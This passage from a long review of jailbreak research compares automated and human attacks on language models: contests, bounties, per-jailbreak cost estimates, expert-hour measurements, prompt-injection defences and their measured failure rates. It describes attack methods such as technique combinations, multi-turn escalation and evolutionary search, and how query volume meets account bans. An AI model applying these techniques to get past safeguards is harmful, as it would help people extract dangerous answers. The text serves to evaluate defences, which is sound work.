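| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The average ranking did not change. PRS came first on all ten models, but the order below it varied. Within the limit, GCG had a success rate of 24% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0% for AutoDAN, but on Gemma2-2B it had 30%, compared with 50% for AutoDAN.

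Boreiko and colleagues conclude that search-based attacks clearly beat those that rely on a language model. Most of that lead comes from PRS, the most successful attack when all were tested under the same conditions. PRS combines search with a handwritten template, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

The results also qualify Jain and colleagues' finding that GCG could hardly get past a perplexity filter. GCG's success rate fell by only four points here, because the search was adapted to use only token swaps that would pass the filter, and because the perplexity limit was lenient. When the limit was strict enough to block 5% of ordinary text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B.

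Computing is also only one of the budgets that a comparison can equalize. Each attack kept its own stopping rule, so some used less computing than others. Counting arithmetic operations leaves out queries to the target, and He and colleagues found that TAP and Best-of-N swapped places when the query limit changed, so a ranking that survives one change of conditions can reverse under another.

### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

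A poor answer usually counts as much as an excellent one in a success rate. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks lower the quality of answers, so they tried their 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so any drop in its score had to come from the attack reducing its ability. The attacks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

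In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken, using questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse biology or school mathematics, jailbroke them with eight kinds of attack, and marked the answers. The "tax" is the same relative loss of accuracy that Zhu and colleagues later measured on Claude models, except that it counts only the questions the model answers. PAIR's tax on school mathematics was as high as 91% on the 70-billion-weight model, whose accuracy fell from 94% to about 8%. Many-shot prompting caused almost no loss of accuracy.

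PAIR rewrites the question, which may change the problem and cause some of the wrong answers. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also told the attacker model to keep the question unchanged and alter only the text around it. In another test, they reworded arithmetic problems to mention bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training would make it refuse. To check that the strange wording did not cause the wrong answers, they kept only problems that the model could solve when the objects were unicorns or other odd but harmless things. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

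They found no clear link between an attack's success rate and its tax, and larger Llama models did not have smaller losses. But in 2026, Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses on stronger models. Their jailbreaks lowered accuracy on five sets of harmless biology questions by an average of 20.4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues tested only jailbreaks that were fixed templates or encodings, which need no language model to construct, so they left out PAIR and TAP, which had caused some of the worst losses in 2025. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak. An attacker who can't check the answers wouldn't know which way was best and might get worse results. The models differed too, and the stronger Claude models were better at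 reading ciphers.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not assume jailbreaks will make a strong model's answers worse. The evidence supports this for single questions, especially those that need recall more than reasoning. Jailbreaks may do more damage on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance on a task with several steps by an average of 40%.

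## Contests between human attackers and automated ones

People have broken several defended systems that automated attacks failed to break. Handmade attacks do take up people's time, and Chen and colleagues count handwork as a weakness because someone has to invent a new attack whenever a developer blocks the old one.

### Four defences that had resisted programs

By 2024, the developers of several new defences were reporting success rates near zero for automated attacks. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, set professional testers against four of them. (This is a different group from the one behind DeepInception.)

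All four defences protected versions of Llama-3-8B. Most of the testers had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. They worked through a chat window, without access to the model's weights or probabilities. Each of 240 HarmBench requests went first to one tester, who had up to 30 minutes. If that tester got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success.

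Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN. They scored the six together, generously counting a request as jailbroken if any one of them succeeded. Human attackers still beat this combined score by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three open defences. On the fourth, a closed model called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet's developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, though under different conditions.

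Some of the gap probably comes from holding a conversation rather than from human skill. More than 91% of the human successes took several messages, whereas the six programs relied on a single message. Crescendo would have been a closer match, but its code was not yet available. Later programs can also hold a conversation, as the reasoning models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study did over ten turns.

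Jailbreaking by hand was slow. A successful jailbreak of Cygnet took 16.5 minutes on average, and the testers spent about 29 minutes per jailbreak if each of the 71 failures used one full session. A successful automated search with PAIR took 34 seconds on the much weaker Vicuna.

Automated scores were also a poor guide to how well human attackers would do. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related open defence, but the human testers had more success against Cygnet. A developer who compared the two using only automated attacks would have picked the defence more vulnerable to people.

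Skilled jailbreakers had more difficulty in a second experiment by Li and colleagues, which used a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. The testers had no technical training in the subject and found 30 minutes too short, so they got unlimited time and spent 240 hours in all. They beat the six programs' combined score by 25.6 points, but succeeded less often than on the HarmBench requests.

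### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

A year later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Developers had originally reported rates near zero for most of the 12. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, blame the earlier tests, in which developers had tried old jailbreaks written for other models or had run standard programs such as GCG without adjusting them to the defence.

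Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which take the defence's design into account. They had four kinds:

- **Gradient search.** This was GCG, with the defence in place during the search.
- **Reinforcement learning.** As in PAIR, an attacker model revises its prompt after each reply and score, here for five rounds. After 32 such sessions per request, training adjusts the attacker's weights towards whatever scored well. The attacker also gets the part of the defence's own paper that explains how it works.
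- **Evolutionary search.** A language model rewrites the best prompts from a pool, and another model scores the results, for up to 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers didn't run every attack on every defence. They chose the ones they thought most likely to work.

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks. RPO adds program-optimised text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests and gradient search on 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, the research that produced both RR and Cygnet, reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of requests.

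No contestants attacked either of these defences. The paper is therefore evidence that, on jailbreaks in the strict sense, a trained program can do very well, including against a defence that had needed human testers a year earlier. But the program had help that an ordinary customer lacks. Its score came partly from the probability the target assigned to harmful text, and its attacker model had no safety training. It also searched separately for each request, so the 100% does not mean any one prompt worked for many requests.

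### The prompt-injection contest

The other ten defences address prompt injection, in which the user is the victim rather than the attacker, unlike in a jailbreak. For example, a calendar entry might contain hidden instructions telling an assistant to email a stranger.

Evolutionary search did well on most of these defences, but its success depended heavily on the model behind them:

| Defence against prompt injection | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
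|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% |

The first two defences change the prompt, the next four are filters, and MELON runs the model twice and compares its actions. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against the remaining two, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

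In the contest, people had to plant instructions that an AI agent would follow, and they beat all 40 challenges. The prize was $8,000 for the highest scorer, with bonuses for the shortest successful prompts.

People succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison makes individual people look far better than they were, because a scenario counted as a human success if any participant managed it, and hundreds may have tried, whereas the search got one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

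Beating every challenge also took many failed attempts. With GPT-5 Mini protected by Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked. These figures slightly understate how often the attacks succeeded, because a submission also had to leave the user's own task intact to count.

The contest shows that a large group of people can find attacks that one run of a good program misses. It is weaker evidence that a skilled person finds attacks better than a program does, and it concerns a different kind of attack from those Chen and colleagues criticised.

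### Why a test should assume an unrestricted attacker

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They take this rule from computer security, where it goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. If a weak attack fails, the developer learns little, because the failure may reflect the attack's limits rather than the defence's strength.

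The paper examines only whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. It makes one exception, for defences that would take more computing power to break than anyone has, as good encryption does. A defence that a cluster of processors can beat in 24 hours doesn't qualify. The paper therefore treats the efficiency of attacks as secondary and leaves improving it to future work.

Yet they also call existing automated attacks slow and expensive, and say that expert humans routinely outperform them. This supports Chen and colleagues' criticism of inefficiency but weakens their criticism of handwork, since by this account handwork often succeeds.

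Nasr and colleagues explain the difference through the history of the field. In research on image classifiers, programs that needed little computing power broke defences more reliably than any person could, and researchers expected the same to be true for language models. But attacking language models has turned out to be more like attacking ordinary computer systems, where experts build an attack for a particular target and use software to help.

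The argument is convincing as a rule for developers who want to claim that a defence is robust. It is less useful for estimating how much misuse a defence prevents, because raising the price of a jailbreak from a few cents to thousands of dollars will stop many people even if a laboratory can still beat the defence. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this, saying that filters can block unsophisticated attackers.

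Their experiments also show how hard it is to separate handwork from automation. The researchers edited the search program's instructions by hand and designed a scoring rule for each defence they attacked with reinforcement learning. They had to watch for cheating too. Against StruQ, the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers also suspect that some human contestants used scripts to submit attempts.

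### Anthropic's classifiers against the public

Anthropic gave human attackers a harder target with Constitutional Classifiers, safeguard classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to a private contest with ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total.

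They sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model, though nine answered more than six. Some of those nine might have counted as universal by FAR.AI's 75% standard. Many of the best reports did well by exploiting the grading, so their answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to release. A system that refuses so many ordinary requests will also block many attacks.

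In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that could get detailed answers to all eight. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight by any means and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

The reported totals are 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 participants passed the first question, which suggests the count leaves out people who did not.

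Nobody passed every level in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a two-person team, passed them all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because its inventor had to rework it for some questions and feed in parts of the answer to the last question. The remaining two participants passed with several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

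The number of failures therefore depends on the definition of failure. Only one universal jailbreak got past Anthropic's classifiers, but four participants got all eight answers. Someone who only wanted the answers would not care whether the same prompt had worked each time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, similarly objected to the private contest, saying that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

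Anthropic reports better results for a later version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an undefended model would. The new system refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so it is much more practical than the 2025 prototype.

The testing is weak evidence that it is also harder to jailbreak. If people could find universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the public challenge, about one per 3,700 hours, they would still have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The standard for success was also stricter than in the private contest, where half the detail was enough. Human testing also cannot rule out successful attacks by programs, which have since got past Anthropic's classifiers too.

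### Bounties in 2025 and 2026

Both companies now pay outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. According to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that worked on a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with classifiers. It has since made the bounty permanent, and researchers it accepts can report jailbreaks at any time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry without triggering moderation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts, a kind of success that Anthropic's definition excluded.

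OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but cut the number of questions from ten to five. This makes a universal jailbreak easier to achieve, unless the questions are harder or the model's defences are stronger. A prompt with an independent 75% chance of success on each question would clear all five about 24% of the time, compared with about 6% for all ten.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI raised the reward because its models had become harder to jailbreak or because it wanted more people to try.

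Anthropic said on 30 June 2026 that it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although it expected people to find narrower ones. It also started a bounty for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. 0DIN, which runs a rival bounty programme, says in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it already had eleven jailbreaks for the model. Both statements could be true, because 0DIN is counting jailbreaks of any kind, not only universal ones. 0DIN also has an interest in showing that models need outside testing. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after the model's launch.

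### From a prize to repeated misuse

Breaking a model's safeguards is easier in some ways in a contest than it would be for a criminal. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a normal service it could update them and investigate accounts that kept triggering them. Participants averaged about 80 chats an hour and had little reason to fear a ban.

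Other conditions may make contests less revealing than real attacks. Organisers often choose who takes part, and some people would rather keep a working jailbreak than report it. The money is also modest. The $55,000 from the public challenge works out at about $15 per hour of work, and almost all participants got nothing. In the private contest, people could collect their reward once they got answers half as detailed as an unrestricted model's, so they had little reason to look for a stronger jailbreak.

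A handmade jailbreak can scale if the work goes into discovering it rather than using it. Anthropic rates the two separately in its draft severity scale. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, but it can score highly for ease of use if it works with a single prompt. The universal jailbreak from the public challenge may have been hard to find but easy to use, since its inventors could apply the same technique to every question.

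The borderline jailbreak was much less useful. Its inventor had to rework it for some questions and already know part of an answer, so most of the non-experts Anthropic is worried about couldn't use it. The testers in Li and colleagues' study also had to repeat their work for each request. At 29 minutes per jailbreak, 100 answers from Cygnet would take about 48 hours.

Developers can also block a successful technique within weeks, forcing attackers to find another. After researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

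## Tests of commercial systems: hours, queries and dollars per jailbreak

Contests show that people can break a defended system, but they give little indication of what a single attacker would have to spend. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 attacks on leading models from four companies. They combined known techniques at random and found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58 each and for Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $278. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

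Government experts who could adjust their attacks did better. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, although one of the best-defended systems took more than seven hours, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Building 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it in a document for the model to complete. Another 21 are additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. The rest are 17 ways of changing the form of the text, including ciphers and images, and six fixed follow-up messages. An attack on the model that refuses soup recipes might combine an unfinished cookbook, a persona and a follow-up asking for more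 detail.

The researchers usually rebuilt a public jailbreak instead of copying it, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones.

The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested two samples. A program put together 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. Both samples were spread about evenly over the 23 request-carrying techniques, which kept the tester from refining a single favourite.

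Each attack had to pass three rounds in at least one of the five domains. It had to succeed on at least four of eight requests from that domain, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of all 72. The early rounds save a lot of money and should reject few good attacks. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests would fail the first round less than 3% of the time.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per random success |
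|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

The difference between Grok and Gemini is too large to be explained by chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for their random success rates are about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. The settings do not explain the gap between the weak and strong models either. Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning level, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, while Claude and GPT ran at a medium level in the first round.

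### Why biology held on all four models

No attack was universal in biology on any of the four models, most likely because all four companies block most biology requests before the model writes anything.

Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often each service rejected it at this early stage. Gemini's service rejected 97% to 100% of the biology requests but at most 3% in any other domain. Grok's rejected 81% to 83% in biology, 39% in chemistry and at most 8% elsewhere. Claude Fable 5's rejected every request in all five domains. These figures are for undisguised requests, so they do not show how often the same filters caught a jailbreak, but they closely match the jailbreak results.

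A service can also resist attacks without relying on a filter of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected few chemical or explosives requests before the model responded, but the attacks still failed in both domains. The model's own refusals or a check on its answers must have stopped them.

The researchers had also tested the previous version, Grok 4.3, two weeks earlier. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. An update that blocks an attacker's methods in one domain can therefore leave them working in the others.

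### What the expert added

The raw totals understate how much the expert helped, because the expert wrote only half as many attacks. On Grok, the expert had about six times as many successes (385 against 63), but each expert attack was 12 times as likely to be universal as a random one. On Gemini, it was 26 times as likely. Someone trying attacks one by one would need an average of 16 random attacks or 1.3 expert attacks to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, and 56 random or 2.2 expert attacks for Gemini.

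The expert found the same weaknesses as the random attacks. Both worked best on the same combinations of model (Grok or Gemini) and domain, and across the ten combinations their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mainly kept techniques with a good record and left out those that add nothing or reduce success. The expert's jailbreaks were also much more likely to work in three or more domains, whereas most of the random ones worked in only one.

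This partly supports Chen and colleagues' complaint about handwork, since one person's experience made a large difference. But the work produced hundreds of reusable attacks, none tailored to a particular model. A program might also learn much of what the expert knew. The random results show which techniques raise the success rate, so an attacker could drop the useless ones and search again. The study did not test this, and because it used only one expert, it can't show how much the results depend on that person.

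### How the researchers estimated the cost

The $58 and $278 figures are the amount spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of roughly $3,650 for the random attacks on Grok and $5,000 for those on Gemini.

Timm and colleagues point out that a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and that ten successes may be minor variations on the same idea. They therefore also estimated the cost for an imaginary attacker who goes through random attacks one at a time. This attacker tries each one on eight requests and keeps it if at least four succeed. To be confident that the attack clears the 75% bar, the attacker then tests it on 103 requests in all, and stops at the first attack that passes. The expected cost is

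$$\text{cost} = c \times [\,8 + s\,(103-8)\,] \times \frac{n}{W} \times r$$

where *c* is the average price of one attempt, *s* is the average chance that an attack passes the first check, *n* is the number of attacks in the sample and *W* is the number of them expected to pass both checks. The last term, *r*, is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and higher if many are near-duplicates.

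Suppose each attempt costs five cents and, out of 1,000 attacks, 100 pass the first check and 50 pass both. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per attack, which costs about 88 cents, and needs an average of 20 attacks to find one that passes both checks. The average total is $17.50, or $35 if duplicates double the number of attacks needed.

When no attack succeeds, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers then set *W* to 3, because if three successes were expected, the chance of finding none would be only about 5%. This gives a lower bound on the expected cost.

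| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

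FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares jailbreak costs of $58 and more than $14,000, but the first number is a simple average and the second comes from the imaginary attacker. In the table, which gives a fairer comparison, Claude and GPT cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to jailbreak as Grok outside biology, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. The post also wrongly describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The full study found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

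### How far to trust the dollar figures

Timm and colleagues report the same lower bound of $14,200 for all four models and both kinds of attacker. By the formula, the bound should vary with each company's prices, and it should be much lower for an attacker who discards bad attacks after eight requests than for one who tests every attack 103 times. The figure seems to be a common ceiling, so it can't be used to compare Claude with GPT, or either of them with Grok's biology safeguards.

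It is also an average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending less than $1,500.

Many jailbreaks could also exist even if a search finds none. If 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations were universal, there would be 300,000 of them, yet a random sample of 1,000 combinations would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The failure of all 500 expert attacks makes so large a number less likely, but it cannot rule out a smaller one.

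Prices for the weaker models depend heavily on the method too. For Grok in the cyber domain, the launch post gives $24, while the imaginary attacker pays $206. The larger figure includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and an allowance for near-duplicates. The ranking is more dependable than any of the prices, because varying the assumptions changed the dollar amounts but not the order. Grok was always cheapest, followed by Gemini, with Claude and GPT far above both.

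None of the prices include labour. They apply only if the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took skilled people time to build, and the company never closes the attacker's account.

### What fixed attacks miss

The attacks in this study never change in response to a refusal. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust to the target, such as GCG, because running them for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can work especially well on the most robust models. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

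Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 commercial models with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker kept trying. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4. On Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, it rose by more than 54 percentage points. Three Amazon models resisted conversations better than single messages. A model's rank in a test of fixed attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist a persistent attacker.

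Two groups tested GPT-5.5 in 2026. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was universal in any domain. But experts at the UK AI Security Institute had already developed a universal jailbreak for cyber requests in six hours, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. These included requests in which the model acted as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

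FAR.AI and the institute may not have tested quite the same system. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute reported the jailbreak, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger ones, although the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Even so, the case shows why readers should interpret "no universal jailbreak found" in light of the kind of attacker who was looking.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

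The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The experts needed ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours "between model generations". The comparison involves only two systems, which the institute doesn't name, though the wording makes it sound like a trend across the industry.

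The two times also measure different kinds of work. For the first system, the testers found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time its discoverer spent. For the second, they had to invent a jailbreak. Part of the 40-fold increase therefore comes from the lack of a ready-made attack on the second system. This still helps the developer, because most attackers depend on ready-made attacks, but it doesn't mean that inventing a jailbreak had become 40 times harder.

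In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his work leading the institute's testing team, Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". In his examples, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful topics. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies does not give a separate time for cyber requests, but if they were among the ten-minute topics, the six hours for GPT-5.5 would be a large improvement.

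The UK AI Security Institute pays its staff up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Over 1,700 working hours, that is about $115 an hour, so seven hours of expert work costs roughly $800 and ten minutes roughly $19. Neither sum would deter a well-funded group. Finding someone with the skill is harder than paying them, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent about 3,700 hours to produce one undisputed universal jailbreak.

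Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, and much less to models becoming more capable. In data from a public contest, a model's score on an advanced science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Timm and colleagues similarly suggest that the strongest safeguards they tested took more than a year of repeated improvement.

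This seems to conflict with Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable models were harder to jailbreak. But they left out the early Llama models that fitted the pattern worst, and their attackers were programs of limited ability, whereas the contest attackers were people. The contest also covered models from companies that had put very different amounts of work into safeguards.

### Why a cheap attack can still use too many queries

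In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that produced universal jailbreaks against leading safeguard classifiers for a few hundred dollars. The search took more than 600,000 queries and relied on a jailbreak found by people to overcome the model's own refusals.

At a few hundred dollars for 600,000 queries, each query costs a small fraction of a cent, so the price alone would stop hardly anyone. The number of queries is a much bigger obstacle for an attacker who has to use ordinary accounts. If half of the queries set off a warning and the company closed each account after 50 warnings, the search would use up 6,000 accounts. The attacker would have to keep opening new ones without the company noticing what they had in common.

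Warnings can also make later attempts less likely to work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a wider range of risky requests when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company looks for misuse both during and after conversations. An attacker's early failures can therefore change how the system responds to later queries, an effect that a laboratory test with a cooperative company does not measure.

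FAR.AI's random search would attract attention too. In the first round, it sent 40,000 prompts to each model, or more than 600 for each universal jailbreak found on Grok and more than 2,200 for each one on Gemini. An attacker who stopped at the first success would send fewer prompts, but would still send a long series of plainly harmful requests before finding it.

Account bans mainly slow down the search for a jailbreak. Someone who reuses a finished universal jailbreak may trigger too few warnings to be banned, so the company has to find and block the jailbreak itself.

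Attackers can combine skilled work with automation. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot in various ways for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used their own program to send it thousands of prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave detailed instructions. A criminal would have to do this without being noticed. The institute shares such findings with the companies so that they can repair their systems.

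### Results on newer models

The July results are already out of date for some companies. In August 2026, a separate ranking by the security company F5 supported FAR.AI's, with Claude Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not*, 2026). But in F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third and Claude Fable 5.1 is seventh. Only a few points separate the leading models, so their exact order means little, but Grok's rise suggests that a company can fix a weak model within months.

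OpenAI reports a similar improvement in *Path to Astra*. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates the progress, because the tests use fixed prompts that OpenAI's attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training, to check that GPT-6 Astra had not merely learned to recognise its training examples.

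At 59%, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with about two-fifths of these prompts, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, in cyber or any other area. OpenAI tests the model without its classifiers, while FAR.AI attacked the complete service, which rejected 81% to 94% of undisguised cyber requests before the model answered. The classifiers probably account for much of the protection, though the prompts differed, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

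OpenAI also tests the model against attackers that adjust their approach over several messages. In the GPT-6 Astra System Card, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts. This represents a persistent attacker better than an average over single prompts does. GPT-6 Astra beat earlier models here too, but the result again covers the model alone and doesn't include how much money or expert time the attacks took.

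### An old jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The criticism that handmade jailbreaks need constant replacement assumes that developers block the old ones, which the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently did not do. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, took a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it unchanged on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The newer model had refused every harmful request when they asked directly, but it complied with all of them when they used the jailbreak.

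The attack took about 15 minutes of effort and needed access only to the user's message. The researchers also built two attacks of their own, which took 45 and 150 minutes and required more control than a public chat page offers. On this model, they succeeded on 99.6% of requests, which was no better than the first attack, which anybody could copy.

The old jailbreak counts as adaptable under Chen and colleagues' Definition 2 because it works on the updated model, even though nobody adapted it. The test is evidence about the developer, because an attacker needs adaptability only if the company responds to known attacks. Anthropic blocked Amazon's Fable 5 technique within weeks, whereas a DeepSeek user could keep using the same jailbreak after the model changed. One jailbreak on one pair of models doesn't show how often this happens, though the Grok results also suggest that many attacks survive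 an update.

The jailbroken model also remained useful. Struppek and colleagues found that it kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write most of the harmful requests they needed to test other companies' models.

DeepSeek can add filters to its own service and train its next model to refuse this jailbreak. But it released the model's weights, so it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone who runs one of those copies can keep using the jailbreak.

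## Records of real misuse

Chen and colleagues worked out what a rational attacker would want, but most attackers who left records used simpler methods than those in research papers. They copied prompts from the internet, claimed to have permission, or switched to a model that didn't refuse. Some tried to make one trick work for all their requests, a form of universality. The records contain little sign that anyone searched for new jailbreaks automatically or counted queries.

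### Jailbreak prompts shared in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active, a Discord user, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Adapting jailbreaks this way is manual work, and only a few people seem to have had the patience for it.

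The researchers grouped similar prompts into 131 families. People shared the small families for 42 days on average and the large ones for 208. These figures measure how long a family circulated, which may be longer or shorter than the time its prompts worked.

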